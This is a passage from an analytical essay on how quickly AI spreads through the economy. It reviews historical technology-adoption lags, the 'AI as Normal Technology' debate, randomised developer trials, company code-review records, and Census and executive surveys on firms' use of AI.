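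*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of its estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average arrival lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
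| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Digital technologies do seem to arrive faster, but the figure for 4G counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. The lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Electric vehicles have a long lag because Fink and colleagues date them from a 1973 General Motors prototype. AI's lag would be decades if measured from the first neural networks, but very short if measured from ChatGPT.

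There is good reason not to extend Fink and colleagues' trend lines to AI. For a technology invented in 2022, the lines would give a lag of about ten years in advanced economies and eight in developing ones, but advanced economies have usually adopted new technologies decades before the global average.

For AI, the greater problem is that knowing a technology has arrived tells us little about how much people use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that, after the average technology arrives, developing countries use it about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. They set the advanced-economy average to zero for each technology, so their data can't show whether rich countries now fully use new inventions any sooner than they once did. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow the usual S-shaped curve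 when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. An S-curve can describe how many firms have started to use AI, but it may be a poor guide to how much of their work AI does.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did. Their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", compares AI with electricity and the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the essay as arguing that AI methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales, and that transforming the economy will take decades.

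Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The last two together make up diffusion.

1. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Researchers have to solve hard scientific problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that many remain. (They also hold that AI progress itself needs lessons from deployment.)
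2. Innovation turns those capabilities into products, such as an AI code editor. A capable model is still a long way from a useful product. The recommendation systems of social media companies run on increasingly general models, but can still need about a million lines of other code.
3. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the products, for instance by making simple apps with AI. They have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong.
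4. Adaptation is the stage at which organisations and laws change. This often requires many people to act together, so its speed is hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the cost of not replacing it has become obvious.

The limits are tightest where mistakes can kill people. The essay claims that transforming most fields will take decades, and Prospect describes two of its supporting examples. Hospitals have tried AI tools that predict sepsis, but these often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations come up on the road.

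Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in September 2025 in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, and some readers took this as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They said the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025. They explained that they had hardly mentioned AI that improves itself because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, so a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself.

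Yudkowsky could use most of this as evidence for the friction reply, but Narayanan and Kapoor, the two computer scientists, disagree with him about superintelligence, which they regard as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They warn that anyone who mixes their view with the one that expects superintelligence soon risks an "inconsistent hodgepodge". The friction reply mixes the two by combining slow diffusion with fast progress towards superintelligence. If laws and organisations can restrain AI, they should restrain a superintelligence too, unless it is clever enough to get around them, as Yudkowsky expects.

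In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their speed limits on AI adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but not their views on risk. They agreed that these limits don't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They rely on society's defences against misuse instead. But a small group with a decisive tool wouldn't have to wait either, whether it meant to attack somebody or to carry out a pivotal act. Slow diffusion can therefore delay AI's economic benefits without delaying its most dangerous uses.

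*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and doesn't show how much AI itself differs from earlier inventions. Earlier technologies, it says, gave people better tools to think with, whereas AI does some of the thinking. The reply also argues that if the failure of past predictions of sudden change were enough to rule out the next one, nobody could ever predict a change larger than earlier ones.

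That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but a weaker one to the forecast of slow diffusion, which assumes only that institutions will delay AI as they have delayed other technologies. To show that AI will spread faster, critics have to find something about it that shortens one of the four stages.

### Wide use and deep use

People have started using AI quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Surveys collected in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* put adoption in the United States at 62 percent by May 2026, for work and personal use combined. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with technologies going back to household electricity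 and concludes that people are adopting it faster than most technologies in history.

Price explains part of the difference. In the 1980s, a household had to buy an expensive personal computer before it could use one, whereas a chatbot is free to try and runs on a phone that most people already own. A company can also give hundreds of millions of people a better model on the day it is ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but say that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They discuss an August 2024 survey in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent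 of work hours. The economists estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI made each of those hours 25 percent more productive.

These numbers are two years old, and light use can quickly become heavy. If the share of work hours doubled every year from August 2024, it would pass half in just under four years starting from the top of the range, and in between six and seven years starting from the bottom. If it doubled every three years, reaching half would take between 11 and 20 years. The number of people who have tried AI doesn't show which of these cases is more likely. Firms' reports of their own use are separate evidence.

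*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the survey missed the heaviest use because it asked individuals and left out companies that connect AI directly to their own software. For example, an AI that processes invoices overnight takes up nobody's working hours. The essay also argues that smartphones, search and social media, which took off in years rather than decades, are better comparisons for AI. They are good comparisons for consumer uptake but less useful for hospitals or factories, because people can start using a search engine without reorganising anything.

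ChatGPT's own history includes both slow and fast adoption. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, that number had apparently only doubled a year later, once the people who were curious about it had tried it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Their use rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the default so that GPT-5 chose the model automatically and users didn't have to learn anything.

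An AI company can remove an obstacle like that overnight because it controls the product, but not how doctors work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

### AI that installs itself

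People had to redesign work around earlier technologies, for example by planning single-floor factories for electric motors. An AI that could do any remote worker's job might do much of its own integration. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, read the manuals, run the new process alongside the old one to compare results, and answer the staff's questions. Integration costs should then fall as AI improves, as Christiano's view requires.

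Such an AI might also require less reorganisation, because firms already know how to give work to remote workers. A firm that puts an AI in an existing job resembles the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, but the firm has more to gain. It saves a salary and can add more AI workers for the price of the computing.

How much of the delay AI could remove by installing itself depends on how much of the delay is technical work. Suppose a firm needs a year to bring in an AI system, with six months of technical work and six months of negotiating contracts, obtaining security approval and persuading managers. If AI does the technical work ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.6 months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from work that AI can't easily speed up. They say the parts of a job AI speeds up are rarely the bottleneck,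 because earlier software has already captured much of the available gain, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest.

Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators had an AI agent build an app and submit it to Apple's App Store, and Apple approved it. People had to intervene five times, but four of those times were because of Apple's requirements or flaws in the test's set-up. For example, Apple deliberately prevents software from approving its own two-factor login, so a person had to do it. The agent did nearly all the technical work, and most of the remaining work was getting permission. The researchers also found some evidence that Apple's reviews have begun to take longer because of apps written with coding agents, which suggests that speeding up the work before an approval step can lengthen the wait for approval.

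Permission may be easy to give when only an app is at stake, but a firm that lets AI rebuild its payroll has more to lose. In February 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a study with Stephan Rabanser that tested 14 models, released over 18 months, on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced faults. Accuracy had improved substantially over the 18 months, but reliability had improved only modestly. Scores for consistency across repeated attempts ranged from 30 to 75 percent, and on one benchmark most models did no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The tests predate the models of mid-2026.

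Small error rates matter in long projects. If an integration has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it works on the first attempt only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it works 90 percent of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan think high-stakes autonomous work requires between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliability. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last, so they reject a straight-line projection in which reliability reaches 100 percent in three years. They call their findings tentative.

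In 2025, OpenAI was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. An AI that could replace those engineers would remove one source of delay. But it might arrive late, because a system that can install itself in an unfamiliar firm must already be able to do most of what a skilled remote worker does. The less capable AI that comes before it would still need people to integrate it.

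### Competition as a force for adoption

Competition may also push firms and countries to adopt AI. A firm that won't use AI could lose customers to cheaper rivals, and a single permissive country could eventually lead the others to adopt it too.

Comin and Hobijn's country histories provide some support. Japan was far behind the West until the Meiji restoration of the 1860s opened the way to industrialisation, and steam and motor ships arrived there much later than in other countries that are now rich. Japan adopted other nineteenth-century inventions about as quickly as those countries did, and twentieth-century inventions faster than their average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as rich countries did.

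These countries caught up over decades. Japan's income per person rose from 42 percent of the average for the rich countries in the comparison in 1870 to only 56 percent in 1920. Comin and Hobijn also measure when countries adopted technologies, not why, so rivalry may not have been the cause.

Countries can fall behind for decades without being forced to adopt new technologies faster, as Latin America's experience shows. Its countries adopted technologies invented before 1950 faster than average but later ones more slowly than average, even as East Asian economies overtook them. Falling behind might have forced them to speed up if the consequences had been more sudden, as they could be with AI.

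Competition also requires that customers can switch to a rival that is free to adopt the technology. An airline unhappy with air traffic control can't switch to a better provider, and a hospital that bans AI diagnosis loses few patients if the law bans it everywhere. Even in an open market, late adopters may have less to gain than early ones. Fink and colleagues describe models in which the benefit of adopting a technology shrinks as more firms use it, because competition has already eroded the profits.

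Competition can also force firms to adopt AI without making them produce much more. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services and scientific research as examples. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and longer filings, neither can stop without hurting its case, but the court may settle no more disputes than before. Widespread adoption in such a profession would add little to GWP, even though many rival organisations would own capable AI and know how to use it.

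Even when competition pushes firms to adopt AI, it takes time. Suppose a firm built around AI has 5 percent of a market and doubles its share every year, which would be extraordinary growth for a business that makes physical goods. The firm would still need a little over three years to pass half the market. Rivals could respond sooner by copying it, but they would have to reorganise, and a government that had banned the technology would first have to change the law. Competition could ruin firms that refuse to adopt AI within a few years, but a takeoff of a few months would be over before most of them had lost many customers.

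## Trials and workplace records: from faster tasks to finished work

Even a firm that adopts AI quickly can lose much of the time it saves on one task to a bottleneck at a later step. Researchers have measured this loss best in software, which should be one of the easier fields for AI to change because programmers already work on computers, face little regulation, and adopted AI early.

### Controlled trials

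In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI or which tasks they use it for, so differences between keen and reluctant users don't distort the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. On tasks where they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

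Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Their mistake is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code had become popular. Agents carry out a task over many steps instead of only suggesting the next line of code. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

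METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept others away. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown.

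In ordinary office work, AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, with management consultants. *Does AI Actually Increase Productivity?* (Brody, 2025) reports that 758 Boston Consulting Group employees took part and that AI made them more productive only at certain tasks. At tasks beyond the model's abilities, they did worse with AI than without it. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between the two kinds of task.

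*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on developing new ideas, tested whether AI can give one person the benefits of working in a team. PYMNTS's article of the same name draws the lesson that one person with AI can equal two without it. But a better proposal is still an early step, and a company whose staff have twice as many good ideas may not be able to develop twice as many products. Workers may also spend the time they save on extra work. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers, where AI made employees more productive but didn't reduce their workload.

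Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested AI assistance with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt a set of tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

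The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, and calculated afterwards that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

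The AI group did get further through the work, with a larger share succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped people complete the early steps without increasing the number who finished.

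### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

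At one company, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use, but it still took ten months to reach its target.

Some of the increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use did not change. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14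 to 42 percent, depending on the method.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the gain doesn't appear to come from people splitting one change into several, which targets like this one encourage. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. Across the company, pull requests increased 3.1-fold while reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less closely. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

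If the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the share with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, the number that people commented on grew roughly 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on written comments for 39 percent of pull requests, and reviewers could not have written more than they did, the total would also have grown only about 1.7-fold. The company achieved the rest of the increase by relaxing its own checks, which a hospital or an airline might need a regulator's permission to do.

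He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures could miss faults that take longer to appear. He and colleagues also did not measure what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

After adjustment for size, AI-written pull requests still took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

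### From code to software that people use

A merged change may never reach a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains as far as published software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, on more than 100,000 developers, and records of when each began using AI. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

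They compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, with agents that write code alongside a programmer and autonomous agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows how weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Its last column is the sum of the three effects.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a programmer | Autonomous agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
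| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears between lines of code and files. Part of this loss may not be real, because AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same job. Little more disappears between commits and pull requests. The later loss is harder to dismiss. Output falls from 2.5 times its old level for pull requests to 1.3 times for releases, the numbered versions that developers publish. Between these stages, people have to review the changes, combine them and decide when the result is ready.

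Comparing 180 percent more commits with 30 percent more releases slightly overstates how much of the gain is lost before release. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases, so the release figure excludes them. Without them, commits rise by 145 percent, still almost five times the rise in releases. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a release with three times as many new features still counts as one. The release figure also covers only a minority of the developers, because Demirer and colleagues had to exclude anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption.

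Demirer and colleagues fitted a version of the weak-link model to the results for autocomplete. The best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that arrives at each stage and the human effort needed there, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. They call this evidence suggestive because the model is highly simplified. For agents that work alongside a programmer, the same model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. They think this is because agents also help with the later stages, while autocomplete helps only with typing. If so, the loss should shrink as AI takes over more of the process, which would fit Christiano's view.

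Another study found that AI can write a large share of code while adding little to the total. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. In their 2026 data release, they estimated that this raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Most of the AI-written functions presumably replaced ones that people would otherwise have written.

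Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps in Google's store rose from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. But the apps released in 2025 attracted no more total use in their first three months than those released in 2024. For iPhone apps, the researchers measured use by counting ratings because they couldn't see downloads. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

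The new apps may be worse, or good apps may be harder to find among so many others. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. People also have limited time for their phones, which better coding models won't increase. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, so AI could be having a larger effect there than in the app stores.

### Friction or insufficient capability

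These small effects on finished work support the friction reply only if something other than the AI's abilities keeps them small. If they are small because the AI makes too many mistakes, a better model would solve the problem.

The two explanations can look identical in workplace records. Suppose an AI writes a change in ten minutes and a colleague spends an hour checking it. The records show 70 minutes of work, whatever the reason for the check. If one change in five contains a serious mistake, the hour is needed because the AI is unreliable. If only one in 10,000 does, and company rules still require the hour, the delay is mostly friction.

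At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers merged AI-written changes about as often as other changes, and the AI-written ones needed no more rounds of review. This suggests that at least some of the extra waiting was friction. But developers may have given AI the safer tasks, and reviewers who are short of time can miss mistakes.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the organisation and the model independently. Suppose a model raises output by 5 percent in ordinary firms. If the same model raises it by 40 percent in firms that have reorganised around AI, friction was holding back the ordinary firms. If a better model raises output by 40 percent in ordinary firms that change nothing else, the old model was not good enough. Both could be true, so the experiment should also test the better model in reorganised firms. None of these studies covers all four combinations,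 but several cover part of the comparison.

Little besides the AI changed between METR's two trials. The same ten developers went from being slower with AI to apparently being faster within about a year, which suggests that the early tools had not been good enough. But the developers also had time to learn, and METR's doubts about the second trial apply to this comparison too.

Demirer and colleagues studied developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. AI's effect on how many commits they made levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. People who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that model improvements explain the growth better than practice does. But commits come early in the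 process, so this doesn't show that better models raised the number of releases.

He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from the effect of rising use. As a check, they tested for a jump in output after an imaginary model release in August 2025 and found one as large as those after the real releases. The company's use of AI was growing so fast that they would have found a jump at almost any date. The same problem could also affect the Claude Code result, although the comparison with autocomplete makes that result more convincing.

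Within the company, AI's effect also depended on the age of a project's code repository. AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Company-wide rules can't explain the difference, since the same company owned both. But the newer repositories also used newer technology, which the AI may have handled better. Old code could therefore cause friction because it is awkward to connect to new tools, or it could be too difficult for the AI. The developers in METR's first trial also worked on mature projects, which may help explain why AI slowed them down.

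In the biology trial, the problems came from the models' limited capability, since participants faced almost no organisational obstacles. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, and didn't need a manager's approval. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but the two groups were right at about the same rate.

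The participants' inexperience probably mattered too. About 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and the people who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. To find out how much the results depend on the user and how much on the AI, researchers could repeat the trial with trained biologists using the same models and with novices using newer ones.

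*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of reorganisation while keeping the AI the same. It reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, split into two groups. According to a short online summary, *Harvard INSEAD AI Training Experiment*, both groups received the same AI tools, credits to pay for them and technical training. One group also learned how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. Firms in that group found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times the other group's, yet they wanted no more workers than the other group and 39.5 percent less outside investment.

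Both groups had the same tools, so the quality of the AI cannot explain the difference. Many firms were getting less from AI than they could have because they didn't know where to use it. However, the revenue figure is a poor guide to what a typical firm would gain, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. An older company might also gain less from the same advice, because it has more to reorganise.

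The experiment supports the claim that friction is real, but it also suggests that some of it is easy to remove. The experiment added only information to the startups' three-month programme. If managers mainly lack ideas about where to use AI, an AI that understood their business might supply those ideas.

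## Surveys and official statistics on firms and jobs

Trials and company records describe selected groups of workers and firms. Surveys and official statistics cover far more of the economy, but with less detailed questions, such as whether a business has used AI at all.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it by the end of June.

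Those firms were asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that a software company would not know how to answer, and that the wording left out AI used in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells software for managing business spending, so it has an interest in the subject. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about use in "any business function", and the measured rate nearly doubled to 18 percent. It stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and had reached 22 percent by July, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

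| Period | Old question: producing goods or services | New question: any business function |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | |
| End of June 2025 | About 9% | |
| Just before the change | Roughly 10% | |
| November 2025 | | 18% |
| July 2026 | | 22% |

Joining the two columns makes it look as if use grew sixfold in under three years, but multiplying the growth within each column gives a little more than a tripling. Poleg, who tracks the figures on a public dashboard, leaves a visible break in the chart for this reason.

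The new question gives a rough idea of where American firms are on an adoption curve. Between November and July, the ratio of users to non-users grew by a little under 30 percent. If it keeps growing at that pace, half of firms will use AI by about the end of 2029 and 90 percent by about 2035. But these dates are sensitive to small errors in the starting figure. If the true figure was 19 percent rather than 18, AI use would not reach half of firms until early 2031.

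The headline rate counts a firm with six employees the same as one with 60,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32 percent of workers, because large firms use it more. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows that by August 2026, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it.

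Companies that use AI often don't use it for much. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of them used it in three business functions or fewer. A company counts as a user even if only one bookkeeper asked a chatbot for help last week. The survey question can also miss use, since a manager may not know what employees do on their own accounts.

At this level of adoption, firms that use AI would have to produce about four times as much as before for total output to double, as Christiano's prediction requires. This assumes that these firms initially produce 32 percent of output, matching their share of employment, and that all other firms' output stays the same.

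### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, according to People Matters, a trade publication. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

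They expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4 percent and its output by 0.8 percent, and cut its employment by 0.7 percent. The output forecast equals less than 0.3 percent a year, compared with the 19 percent a year needed to double output in four years.

The executives in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* were surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 about the previous three years, most of which came before AI agents worked well. Their answers are weak evidence about deployment friction because the AI of 2023 and 2024 might have changed little even in a firm that used it fully.

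A more recent survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm, covers the period when agents improved. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI at their organisations. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year before. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22 percent. A company counts as scaling if it has moved past experimenting and piloting in at least one function. No more than about 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function.

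The share of respondents who said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes did not rise. It was 37 percent in 2026, compared with 39 percent in 2025 according to IT Brief Australia, and McKinsey treats the two figures as essentially the same. Yet 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

One explanation is that firms are still reorganising and the profits will come later, as the J-curve implies. Another is that people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The survey can't distinguish between these. The 37 percent figure also counts companies rather than money, so it would not have changed even if AI's contribution had doubled at every company that already reported one. There is little sign of such growth, because the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to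 AI and called its impact significant also stayed flat, at about 6 percent.

Profit can understate AI's effect on the economy. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them to lower prices. Customers would then receive most of the benefit, and an executive could truthfully say that AI had not raised earnings.

McKinsey's respondents are also unusual. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, about four times the rate in the Census Bureau's data. Among respondents whose company size McKinsey reports, more than a third worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, and very few American businesses are that large. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. The change from one year to the next is more informative than either year's figures, since McKinsey says the two samples had similar characteristics.

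Executives seem to predict adoption better than its consequences. Firms' answers to the Census Bureau in early 2025 accurately predicted how many would soon use AI. But 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and only 14 percent in 2026 said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39 percent.

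Finance chiefs also report wide use and small effects. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers. In the May version of the paper, they call adoption "widespread but shallow" and say that most firms mainly buy subscriptions. They also find a productivity paradox like those that accompanied earlier technologies, and think the likely reason is that extra revenue takes time to arrive.

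In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the researchers explain that they ask executives directly because many shocks besides AI affect a firm's sales and headcount, and an executive can say which changes came from AI. This is an advantage, but it requires the executive to know what would have happened without AI. If a company adopted AI in the same year that it cut prices and opened a new office, it is hard to tell how much of a rise in sales came from AI, because there is no identical company without AI to compare it with. An executive who is cutting jobs because sales are weak may also prefer to blame AI.

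### The obstacles that firms name

About one in five of McKinsey's respondents, and one in four in the technology industry, said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. These costs include the fees AI companies charge for each unit of text their models process. The companies that reported the greatest benefit from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that cost limited their use of coding agents. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, explains that the price per unit has fallen, but the number of units companies use has grown faster.

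Cost differs from the regulators and bureaucracies Yudkowsky describes because it affects the keenest users most and shrinks whenever AI can do the same work for less money. But it could remain an obstacle if demand for computing keeps exceeding supply, and then even a firm with no internal resistance to AI would have to ration it.

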